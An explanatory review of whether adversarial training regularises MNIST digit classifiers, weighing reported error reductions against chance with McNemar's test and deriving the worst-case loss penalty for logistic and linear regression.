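# Adversarial training as a regulariser: does it improve generalisation on MNIST?

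## What adversarial training is and how error on MNIST is measured

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, on inputs that have been altered slightly to make the model do badly on them. It is mainly used as a defence. A small, well-aimed change to an image can make an otherwise accurate network give the wrong answer, and training on such images makes the network more resistant to them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but warns that it usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data.

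Early experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, disagreed about whether adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduces error on ordinary digits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that it lowered a network's error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. In 2015, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, Alhussein Fawzi and Pascal Frossard fine-tuned networks on digits altered in the same way and saw the error on ordinary ones rise. The 2014 improvement amounts to ten images out of ten thousand, which is few enough that chance needs to be ruled out first.

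### The MNIST digits

MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in 1994 from a larger NIST collection. NIST's training digits came from Census Bureau employees and its much harder test digits from high-school students, so the three mixed the two sources to make MNIST's training and test sets alike. They prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000 and traced the digits to their writers. Only 48 census employees wrote nearly half of the official test set, and their neat digits contribute little to error rates.

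The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the best models now miss only a few pathological test images, and that researchers widely consider MNIST too easy. Experiments on it take little compute to repeat, but a new method has very little error left to remove.

Much of the early work used a harder version of the task, permutation-invariant MNIST, in which the model may not use the spatial arrangement of the pixels. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect how well a permitted method does. This rules out convolutional networks, which slide small filters over neighbouring pixels. *Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) reported 0.94% error on the permutation-invariant version and 0.45% with convolutions, using networks whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums.

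Their paper also shows a common way to divide the training images. They trained on the first 50,000 and used the last 10,000 as a validation set to choose the network's settings (its hyperparameters) and when to stop training. To train on the validation images as well, they then continued training on all 60,000 until the fit to the validation images matched the fit they had recorded on the first 50,000 at the best stopping point. None of these choices should depend on the test images.

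### Training, overfitting and regularisers

A network with parameters θ (its adjustable weights) takes an image x and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Training makes many small changes to θ, each of which lowers the average loss on a batch of training images.

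A network overfits when it keeps lowering its training loss by fitting quirks of the training images that do not recur in new ones. Users care about the clean test error, the share of unaltered test images that the network gets wrong. A regulariser is anything added to training to lower that error, often while making the network fit the training data less well. Jeong and Han's lecture slides, *Regularization*, quote a well-known textbook definition: a modification "intended to reduce its generalization error, but not its training error".

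Two regularisers come up constantly in the MNIST experiments:

- Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, either λ times the sum of their squares (L2 weight decay) or λ times the sum of their absolute values (L1), where λ sets the strength.
- Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues, in the maxout paper, describe this as training a huge ensemble of sub-networks that share their weights. Running the full network with its weights scaled down then approximates the average of their predictions.

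A regulariser can shrink the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance, while increasing test error. Some authors judge regularisers by this gap, which can therefore mislead. Suppose a network gets 0.1% of training images and 1.0% of test images wrong, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. If a heavy regulariser changes these figures to 0.9% and 1.2%, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points, but the network misreads twenty more test digits.

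The gap between training and test error is easily confused with test error itself. According to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning*, many modern networks reach zero training error, which makes the gap equal to the test error. Adversarial training makes the training task harder, so the two can differ, and a claim that it "improves generalisation" may refer to either.

### Adversarial examples and how to train on them

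An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount to raise a model's loss or make its answer wrong. The size of the change can be measured by its L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. For example, with pixels scaled from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L∞ norm of 0.25 and an L2 norm of 7, while changing one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both.

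The perturbation size ε is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 0.25 on MNIST. They reasoned that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a change of that size leaves the digit legible to a person.

Their recipe for making adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

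Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. The method keeps only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other change within the L∞ limit would raise it more.

Take an invented "image" of three pixels and a model that computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and converts it into a probability for the correct class with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). With ε = 0.25, the step looks like this:

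| Pixel | Original value | Gradient of the loss | Sign | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.46 | −1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.69 | +1 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.23 | −1 | 0.25 |

The score falls from 1.2 to −0.3, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.77 to 0.43, and the loss rises from 0.26 to 0.85. The model now gives the wrong answer. The score drops by 1.5, which is ε times the sum of the three weights' sizes (2 + 3 + 1). Images are so vulnerable because their 784 pixels add many more terms to this sum, though each pixel still changes by only ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a one-layer classifier's error to 99.9%, so its robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after the attack, was 0.1%.

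Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back to within ε of the original whenever a step takes it outside that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from many random starting points and argued that it is about as strong as an attack using only gradients can be. A network may resist FGSM but not PGD, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack and ε are also given.

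There is more than one way to put such examples into training, and the differences matter later. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) used a mixed objective, which averages the loss on the clean image and the loss on its adversarial version:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x_adv, y), with α = 0.5

The adversarial version keeps the original label and is regenerated at every step against the current network. Perturbed-only training drops the clean term. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attack searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and training searches for the θ that minimises this worst-case loss. Plain fine-tuning, which is simpler than either, starts with a trained network, generates a set of adversarial examples, and trains the network further on them with the ordinary loss.

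### How far an error rate moves by chance

One MNIST test image is worth 0.01 percentage points of error. Suppose a network would get a share p of all possible digits wrong. The test set is only a sample of n such digits, so the measured error scatters around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 1% and n = 10,000 this is about 0.1 points. Yadav and Bottou therefore write a 1% error rate as 1% ± 0.2%, or 80 to 120 mistakes, at 95% confidence. The formula treats each mistake as an independent event. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the scatter from resampling the data in three classification tasks and found a reasonable match. If two networks are tested on separate samples of digits, the noise in the difference between their error rates is √2 times larger, so the difference would have to reach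 nearly 0.3 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

That is too strict for two networks scored on the same images. Both will trip over the same malformed 4s, and shared mistakes carry no information about which network is better. McNemar's test throws them out. Let b be the number of images that only the first network gets wrong, and c the number that only the second gets wrong. If the two are equally good, each of these disagreements is a fair coin toss, and the quantity

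(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When b and c are small it is safer to compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

How the disagreements split can matter more than the gap in error. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) compares two networks that make 30 and 40 mistakes on 10,000 images. If the disagreements split 11 to 1, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time (leaving out the −1 in the formula). If they split 25 to 15, the figure is 11%, too high to conclude much. With the −1 included, a ten-image gap is significant at the 5% level only if the networks disagree on 20 images or fewer. Published error rates give b − c but not b + c, so a reader cannot run the test from a results table.

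Yadav and Bottou are more hopeful and remark that four extra mistakes in 10,000 can be enough to tell two networks apart. By their formula, this holds if the worse network misclassifies four images that the better one gets right and the reverse never happens, but not if the counts are five and one. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to make such similar mistakes.

McNemar's test also does not account for randomness in training. The initial weights, the order of the images and the units that dropout removes all depend on a random seed, so the same method with a new seed gives a different network. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that require too much computation to run more than once, but cautioned that it does not measure this randomness or the effect of drawing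 a different training set. The test compares two particular networks, whereas the dispute over adversarial training is about two methods.

Training several networks per method and averaging their errors reduces the variation between random seeds, but not the variation from the choice of test images. Suppose a method's networks all miss the same 80 test images, and each network has an independent 50% chance of missing each of another 40. The average is 100 mistakes, or 1%. Between seeds, the count has a standard deviation of about 3 images (0.03 percentage points), which averaging ten runs reduces to 0.01 points. But another sample of 10,000 digits might contain 70 or 90 images that every network misses, instead of 80. When both sources of variation are included, averaging ten runs lowers the standard error only from 0.099 to 0.095 points.

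In general, total variance is the sum of data variance and prediction variance (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). Averaging over runs reduces only the prediction variance. Wang's paper is about testing language models, but the same arithmetic applies to MNIST. So does the advice to combine averaging with paired comparison, because pairing reduces the data variance.

Reporting the best of several seeds is a different matter from averaging them. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 identical networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, changing only the seed. Test accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Yet the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by a mere 0.02 points. After a full training run, a lucky seed is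 lucky for those images and hardly any others. (In much shorter runs some of the advantage did carry over.)

Yadav and Bottou checked directly whether MNIST results hold on new digits by scoring old methods on the 50,000 recovered images. A small convolutional network with 0.82% error on the official test set had 1.08% on the recovered images, a difference too large for the usual error bars to explain. The ranking of the methods barely changed. Where it did change, as between networks with 700 and 1,100 hidden units, the official test set had shown no significant difference. Comparisons between methods on MNIST therefore seem more trustworthy than the error rates themselves, provided the difference on the official test set was statistically significant.

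### The question

Whether training on adversarial examples lowers clean test error depends first on the comparison. Beating a network with no regulariser is easier than beating one that already uses dropout, and if random noise of the same size brings the same improvement, the improvement can't be attributed to the attack. The adversarially trained network may also have had more units, a different stopping rule or more careful tuning. Tuning matters because Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of hyperparameters alone adds about as much variance as the random initial weights. The effect may also depend on the training procedure. A mixed objective keeps clean digits in the loss throughout, while perturbed-only training and plain fine-tuning on adversarial examples do not, so there is no strong reason to expect all three to have the same effect on clean digits.

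## The first reported gains on MNIST, 2013 to 2014

The group that drew attention to adversarial examples was also the first to train on them. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, among them Goodfellow, found that an image altered to fool one network tended to fool others, including those with a different number of layers or trained on different images. Errors that many networks share are more likely than errors unique to one network to reflect something the networks all get wrong about the data, so correcting them is more likely to be useful in general. Szegedy's group suspected that training on the altered images might improve accuracy on ordinary ones.

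### A small network and a pool of examples

They tried this on a small network without convolutions, with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool with the clean training digits throughout training. The network used weight decay but no dropout, and its error on clean test digits was below 1.2%. They reported that a network of this size gets 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout.

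The 1.6% baseline looks fair. In their main paper on dropout, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trained a network with about four million weights, compared with roughly 90,000 in Szegedy's. They got 1.62% error with L2 weight decay alone and 1.25% when they added dropout. So Szegedy's small network, trained on adversarial examples, did about as well as a far larger one trained with dropout.

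Reducing the error rate from 1.6% to 1.2% means 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. That difference is about 2.4 standard errors if the two test scores are treated as independent, so it is hard to attribute to the choice of test images. The lead over dropout is only about ten fewer mistakes, or 0.6 standard errors, and could easily be due to chance. These estimates are rough because all three error rates are rounded.

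The 2013 result is difficult to compare with later ones because Szegedy's group saw an improvement only when they also made adversarial examples for the hidden layers. They altered the numbers that one layer passes to the next and trained the layers above on the altered numbers, with a separate pool of examples for each layer. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help considerably more than altered images did. The gain is therefore not evidence that altered images alone lower test error, which the later MNIST experiments tested.

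The experiment was small because adversarial examples took so much computation to make. For each one, the group picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They ran the search with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that takes many steps and needs a fresh gradient at each one, and they had to repeat it with different weights on the size of the change. Training goes through tens of thousands of digits many times, so making a new adversarial example for every digit on every pass was impractical. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that the amount of computation made extensive experiments difficult, and that this was partly why nobody had yet shown the procedure to improve on dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark.

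### The mixed objective

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) replaced the search for adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient. Its training objective gives equal weight (α = 0.5) to the loss on each clean digit and the loss on its altered version. The perturbation size on MNIST was ε = 0.25.

Each update takes two passes through the network. The first runs a batch of clean digits forwards, then works backwards to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Shifting each pixel in the direction of its gradient's sign produces the altered digits. The second pass runs these through the same network, and the update changes the weights to lower the average of the losses on the clean and altered digits. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but the increase is small compared with what L-BFGS requires. Because each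 update generates its own altered digits, there is no need to keep a pool of them.

The altered digits depend on the weights, but training treats them as fixed, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The update therefore doesn't account for how the attack will change when the weights change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried two attacks without this drawback. One adds the scaled gradient itself instead of its signs. The other rotates the vector of 784 pixel values slightly towards the gradient. Neither regularised nearly as well, which they thought might be because these examples are easier to classify.

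They barely tuned the objective. Their first guess, α = 0.5, worked well enough that they tried no other values.

### From 0.94% to 0.84%

The first network they trained this way was the one from the 2013 maxout paper. Goodfellow and colleagues had given it two hidden layers of 240 maxout units each, with every unit taking the largest of five weighted sums, and had trained it with dropout and a limit on the size of each unit's weight vector. Its error of 0.94% was the best result they knew of without unsupervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from images without their labels. Adding the adversarial term to the loss reduced the error to 0.84%.

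As far as the published description shows, this comparison changes only the loss and keeps the architecture and dropout the same, which makes it the best controlled in the paper. It is also a harder test than the 2013 one, because the baseline already had two effective regularisers. The adversarial term removed ten mistakes, whereas in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments dropout removed 37 from a network with L2 weight decay and 30 from one with a limit on the norm of its weight vectors.

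A gap of ten errors is small. If the two scores were independent, it would be only 0.75 standard errors, and two equally good networks would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time.

A paired test could rescue the result, but only if the two networks made nearly the same mistakes. McNemar's test in its simplest form, without the −1, reaches the 5% level for a ten-image gap only if there are at most 26 images (20 with the −1) that exactly one of the networks gets right. The split would be 18 to 8, which means that the adversarially trained network would have to share 76 of its 84 mistakes with the original. Yadav and Bottou use a more lenient, one-sided version, which asks whether the first network is worse and ignores the possibility that it is better. In the notation of McNemar's test, their condition is

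b − c ≥ 1.7·√(b + c)

This would allow 34 images, but a one-sided test is hard to defend here because adversarial training could plausibly raise the error as well as lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not publish the overlap between the two sets of mistakes, but work on other datasets gives some idea of it. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random initial weights or the order of the images, and counted how often the two gave different answers. The networks disagreed nearly as often as they were wrong, with an error rate typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. This held on CIFAR-10, on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and on a set of photographed house numbers.

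If the same holds on MNIST, two networks with about 0.9% error would give different answers on 70 to 90 of the test images. McNemar's test leaves out the few that both networks get wrong in different ways, but the rest would probably still number well above 26. The two maxout networks also had different training losses, so if anything they should disagree more than Jiang's pairs did. If they disagree on 70 to 90 images, a gap of ten or more errors would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The drop from 0.94% to 0.84% is therefore quite compatible with no effect.

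### The 1,600-unit network

The 240-unit network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its training digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was too small to learn to resist them, so they widened both hidden layers to 1,600 units. If each unit still took the largest of five sums, the number of weights rose from about 1.2 million to about 19 million.

Without adversarial training, the wider network did worse than the original, with a test error of 1.14%, which they attributed to slight overfitting. With adversarial training, the difficulty was deciding when to stop. The 2013 procedure stopped training once the error on the validation images had gone 100 epochs (passes through the training set) without falling. In the wider network, this error levelled off and then improved very slowly, while the error on adversarial versions of the validation images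 was still changing. They therefore used the adversarial validation error to choose the number of epochs, then retrained on all 60,000 images.

They did this five times with different random seeds for the initial weights, the choice of training batches and the dropout. Four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. They called this the best result reported on permutation-invariant MNIST, but statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%, which differs by less than one test image. Srivastava and colleagues had reached 0.79% by using dropout to fine-tune a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that first learns to model the images themselves.

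The results allow three comparisons:

| Clean test error | Mistakes in 10,000 | Gap in standard errors, unpaired | What changed besides the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94% to 0.84% | 94 to 84 | 0.75 | Nothing reported |
| 1.14% to 0.782% | 114 to 78 | 2.6 | Possibly the stopping rule |
| 0.94% to 0.782% | 94 to 78 | 1.2 | Width, stopping rule, retraining procedure |

The middle row is the strongest evidence in the paper. Random choice of test images would produce a gap of 2.6 standard errors only about 1% of the time. The missing count of mistakes shared by the two networks matters little here, because McNemar's test would find the 36-image gap significant even if they shared none and so differed on 192 images. The gap would also be significant with the worst of the five runs, which made 83 mistakes.

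Researchers usually try more than one thing before they publish, which makes a lucky result more likely. To correct for this, Yadav and Bottou suggest dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons made on the same test images. By their formula, the 36-image gap would remain significant after about ten comparisons if the networks shared no mistakes, and after many more if they shared a large fraction of them. The ten-image gap is too small to allow for multiple comparisons.

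The weak point of the middle row is its baseline, which is a single run. An unlucky seed is probably not the explanation. The five adversarially trained runs had a standard deviation of 2.7 images. Suppose the baseline varied more than that, by six images from run to run, which is about what one would expect if two runs disagreed at random on 70 images. A gap of 36 would still be far too large for bad luck with the seed. (The small spread among the five runs may mean that networks on MNIST disagree less than Jiang's figures suggest, but five runs are too few to tell.)

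A more serious possibility is that the wide baseline was badly set up. Extra width did not hurt Srivastava and colleagues' networks. With dropout and a limit on the weight vectors, their two-layer network got 1.01% error with 4,096 units per layer and 0.95% with 8,192, although the larger one had more than 65 million weights. Those networks used rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, so the comparison with maxout is imperfect. Still, if extra width did not hurt them, it is unclear why widening the maxout network added twenty test errors. Some of the increase could be noise, since twenty images is 1.4 standard errors. The learning rate and other settings, chosen for 240 units, could also have been unsuitable for 1,600, and Goodfellow and colleagues do not mention retuning them. If the settings were poor, adversarial training may have fixed a problem that better settings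 would have avoided.

*Explaining and Harnessing* also gives no stopping rule for the 1.14% run. If that run used the old rule, based on clean validation images, the baseline may have trained for fewer epochs than the adversarially trained networks. Longer training could have made the overfitting worse, but it could also have helped. Srivastava and colleagues found that their 8,192-unit network did not need early stopping. Running the wide baseline several times, for as many epochs as the adversarially trained networks, would have settled this.

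The bottom row, which compares the best maxout networks with and without adversarial training, matters most to someone who just wants the most accurate network. The gap is 16 images. For that to be significant in a paired test, the two networks could differ on no more than about 66 images, and Jiang's results suggest they would differ on slightly more. Even a significant gap would not show that the adversarial examples were responsible, because width and stopping changed along with the loss. The adversarial examples may still have been necessary for the gain, if they allowed a network of that width to train without overfitting. The 1.14% run is some evidence that they did, subject to the doubts about how it was set up.

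### Controls with noise and meaningless images

Adversarial training does two things at once. It shows the network extra images, and it chooses them to be as damaging as possible. If the first were enough, adding random noise to the digits would work as well and cost less. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with two kinds of noise, adding either +0.25 or −0.25 at random to each pixel, or a random amount between those limits. They then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25:

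| Training | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random ±0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random amount up to 0.25 on each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise gave almost no protection because, in a linear model, random changes to different pixels push the score in different directions and largely cancel, while adversarial changes all push it the same way. If all 784 weights are the same size, the adversarial change moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random change of ±0.25 (28 is the square root of 784). About half of random changes even lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among the noisy versions of an image.

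These noise results measure only resistance to attack, not error on clean test digits. Yet in their summary, Goodfellow and colleagues list noise among the simpler regularisers that failed to reproduce the effect of adversarial training, directly after claiming that adversarial training regularises further than dropout does. A network can remain easy to fool and still become more accurate on clean digits, as dropout networks do, so the table doesn't show whether noise would also have brought the error down to 0.84%. Experiments in 2015 compared noise and adversarial training on clean digits.

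Another control did concern clean test error. Goodfellow and colleagues fed their networks "rubbish" images, in which every pixel is an independent random draw from a normal distribution and no digit is present. They counted it as an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. An ordinary maxout network made this error on 98.35% of 10,000 such images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They were able to train a network that made no such errors at all and classified clean digits as well as before, but its test error did not fall significantly. (Taking one fast-gradient-sign step from a rubbish image was enough to fool it again.)

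This makes it less likely that unusual training images of just any kind will lower the error, but it is little evidence about noise. Training on rubbish images discourages a network from assigning a digit to an image that contains none, while training on a noisy or adversarial 7, which is still a 7, helps it learn which changes to ignore. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave no error rate for the network trained on rubbish, and an improvement of ten images, as in the drop from 0.94% to 0.84%, could easily count as insignificant.

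### Perturbing hidden layers

Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm, for maxout networks, the 2013 finding that adversarial changes to the hidden layers help most. Szegedy's group had used sigmoid units, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so a change of fixed size always matters. Maxout outputs have no upper limit, and when Goodfellow and colleagues altered the hidden layers, training made those outputs so large that a fixed-size change became negligible. Altering the input was therefore usually better.

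Goodfellow and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. In a network whose hidden units have an upper limit on their outputs, altering the input and altering the hidden layers worked about equally well. In maxout networks, they replaced the fixed-size changes with rotations of the hidden layer's outputs, which grow with the outputs, so larger outputs do not make them negligible. These networks trained successfully, but the rotations regularised them much less than altering the input did. Large outputs therefore do not fully explain why the two studies differ. Goodfellow and colleagues called the results inconsistent and gave no test errors for any of these variants.

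They left the last hidden layer alone because only a linear layer and the final conversion to probabilities come after it, and these cannot represent a function complicated enough to resist the changes. Training on altered values there should make the network underfit, and they found that it did. They concluded more generally that adversarial training is clearly useful only when a model has the capacity to learn to resist the attack. They widened the maxout network for the same reason.

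### L1 weight decay

The remaining control tested whether L1 weight decay, an ordinary penalty on the weights, could have the same effect as adversarial training. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. In a linear model, that sum also determines how far an attack can lower the score, so one might expect an L1 penalty with a coefficient near 0.25 to act much like adversarial training with ε = 0.25.

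L1 weight decay on the first layer of a maxout network was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of ε, and training got stuck with more than 5% error on the training digits. Smaller coefficients let the network train but had no regularising benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues did not give test errors for these runs, list the coefficients they tried, or report a similar experiment with L2 weight decay. Unlike the noise results, though, this result concerns regularisation directly. They explained it by arguing that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, especially in a deep network, and keeps penalising the weights even after the network classifies the training digits with confidence. They based this argument on a derivation for logistic regression, where the loss under attack has an exact formula.

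## The mathematics of adversarial training as a penalty

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression sorts images into two classes, such as 3s and 7s, using a single weighted sum of the pixels. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1. The model gives class +1 the probability σ(wᵀx + b), where w holds one weight per pixel, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. The margin of an image is

m = y(wᵀx + b)

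The margin m is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is ζ(−m), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z) is the softplus function. Softplus is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The loss is therefore close to 0 for a confident correct answer and roughly |m| for a confident mistake.

Now let an attacker add a change ηᵢ, no larger than ε in either direction, to each pixel i. The margin changes by y·Σwᵢηᵢ. Each pixel contributes to this sum separately, so the attacker does best by choosing ηᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) everywhere. Pixel i then lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|, and all the pixels together lower it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since the loss rises whenever the margin falls, no allowed change does more damage. The worst-case loss is

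ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))

The fast gradient sign method produces exactly this attack, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −σ(−m)·y·w, whose sign is −y·sign(w).

Goodfellow and colleagues printed the formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)), which is right only for y = +1. For y = −1, the label also reverses the sign of ε‖w‖₁, so the modelled attack lowers the loss. With a margin of 1 and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the true worst-case loss is 0.69 for both classes, but the printed formula gives 0.13 for class −1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the mistake to a label missing from the sign of the gradient. The maxout experiments should be unaffected, since their gradients came from the network itself.

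### How the penalty differs from L1 weight decay

L1 weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The adversarial version puts ε‖w‖₁ inside the softplus function, where its effect depends on the margin. Suppose ε = 0.25 and ‖w‖₁ = 4, so that the attack lowers every margin by 1, and compare it with an L1 penalty whose coefficient is also 0.25:

| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Loss added by the attack | L1 penalty |
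|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1 |

The slope of softplus is always below 1, so the attack adds less to the loss than the L1 penalty does. The two amounts are close only on images that the model already gets badly wrong.

The same thing happens in the training updates. An L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with constant force λ. Under worst-case training, each image pulls with force ε·σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m), which is less than 1% of ε at margin 6. Once the model classifies an image confidently enough to survive the attack, that image has almost no further effect on the size of the weights.

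The penalty can favour larger weights. Doubling w and b takes an image's margin from 6 to 12 and the damage from 1 to 2, so the worst-case loss falls from 0.007 to 0.00005, whereas the L1 penalty would double. For an image with a margin of 0.5, which the attack pushes to the wrong side of the boundary, doubling the weights raises the worst-case loss from 0.97 to 1.31. Worst-case training therefore shrinks the weights when the attack causes many images to be misclassified, and lets them grow when nearly all images are still classified correctly under attack.

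This is also why adversarial training makes underfitting worse. If a model is too simple to keep its margins above ε‖w‖₁, the penalty persists, and for images the model misclassifies under attack, it acts like L1 weight decay with a coefficient between ε/2 and ε. With equally common classes, the optimal weights are all zero if no pixel's average brightness differs between the classes by more than 2ε. At ε = 0.25, the average brightness of at least one pixel has to differ by more than half the full range for the model to learn anything. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that the penalty might not fade, and expected adversarial training to worsen underfitting.

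With ten classes, L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attack can do even more. It penalises the weights of every class as if an attacker could exploit each class separately, but a single change to the image can rarely align with all ten sets of weights.

### A test on 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues tested whether the penalty fades in practice by training logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, using only perturbed images at ε = 0.25. The penalty did not fade. The model's margins started small, where the penalty acts like L1 weight decay, and stayed small for much of training. Its weights kept shrinking until few were left to adjust. The model always reached the same solution, regardless of its initial weights and whether they added weight decay.

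That solution misclassified about 4% of clean test digits and 29% of attacked ones. The ordinary model in *Explaining and Harnessing* misclassified 1.6% and 99%, respectively. The test set contains about 2,000 3s and 7s, so adversarial training added roughly 50 mistakes on clean digits, far more than chance would explain.

This result seems closer to the exception that Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for, although Galloway and colleagues took it as contradicting the idea that the penalty switches off during training. A linear model has little capacity to resist the attack, and the 29% of images that still fail have margins below ε‖w‖₁, where the penalty is strong. The result is weaker evidence about the mixed objective, or about a wide maxout network, which can fit the training digits and their altered versions much better.

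Training failed altogether at ε = 0.5. A worst-case attack of that size can turn every image the same uniform grey, so more capacity would not have helped, although Galloway and colleagues attributed the failure to the model's limited capacity.

Their argument for preferring weight decay starts from the fact that doubling w and b leaves every decision unchanged, so the size of the weights matters only through the loss. If d is an image's signed distance from the decision boundary, positive on the correct side, its margin is ‖w‖₂·d. Weight decay shrinks ‖w‖₂, which flattens the loss, so correctly classified images keep contributing to training and a few difficult ones matter less. An L2 attack of size ε replaces d with d − ε, which moves every image towards the wrong side. If ε is too large, all of the images end up on the wrong side, whereas too much weight decay only causes underfitting.

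The experiment only partly supports that preference. With a coefficient of 3.25, L1 and L2 weight decay also gave about 4% clean error, but their errors under the fast gradient sign attack were 43% and 64%, compared with 29% for adversarial training. Weight decay did better when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. All of these models had much higher clean error than the ordinary model's 1.6%. In further experiments on CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues focused on resistance to attack and showed that a small network with weight decay could beat a much larger adversarially trained one against some large perturbations.

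### Exact results for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, which makes it a poor model of digit recognition but an easier one to solve. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, built their analysis on an exact formula for the worst-case squared error on one example:

(|y − wᵀx| + ε‖w‖₊)²

Here ‖w‖₊ is the dual norm, the most that an input change of size 1 can move the prediction. It is ‖w‖₁ for L∞ attacks and the ordinary length ‖w‖₂ for L2 attacks. They also proved the corrected logistic formula for any norm and a broad class of convex losses.

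When the perturbation size is above a threshold that can be computed from the data, all the weights in the solution are zero. Below a second, lower threshold, the model fits the training data exactly and has the smallest dual norm of all models that do, provided there are more weights than examples and an exact fit exists. Between the two thresholds, if the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero, adversarial training gives nearly the same weights as L1-penalised regression (the lasso) for L∞ attacks and L2-penalised regression (ridge) for L2 attacks.

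Even with a single training example, the best weights can change abruptly as the attack size ε grows. Let y = 1, let x have length 1, and write the weights as w = a·x. The worst-case squared error under an L2 attack is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². The best choice is a = 1, a perfect fit, for any ε below 1, and a = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as the penalty λ grows.

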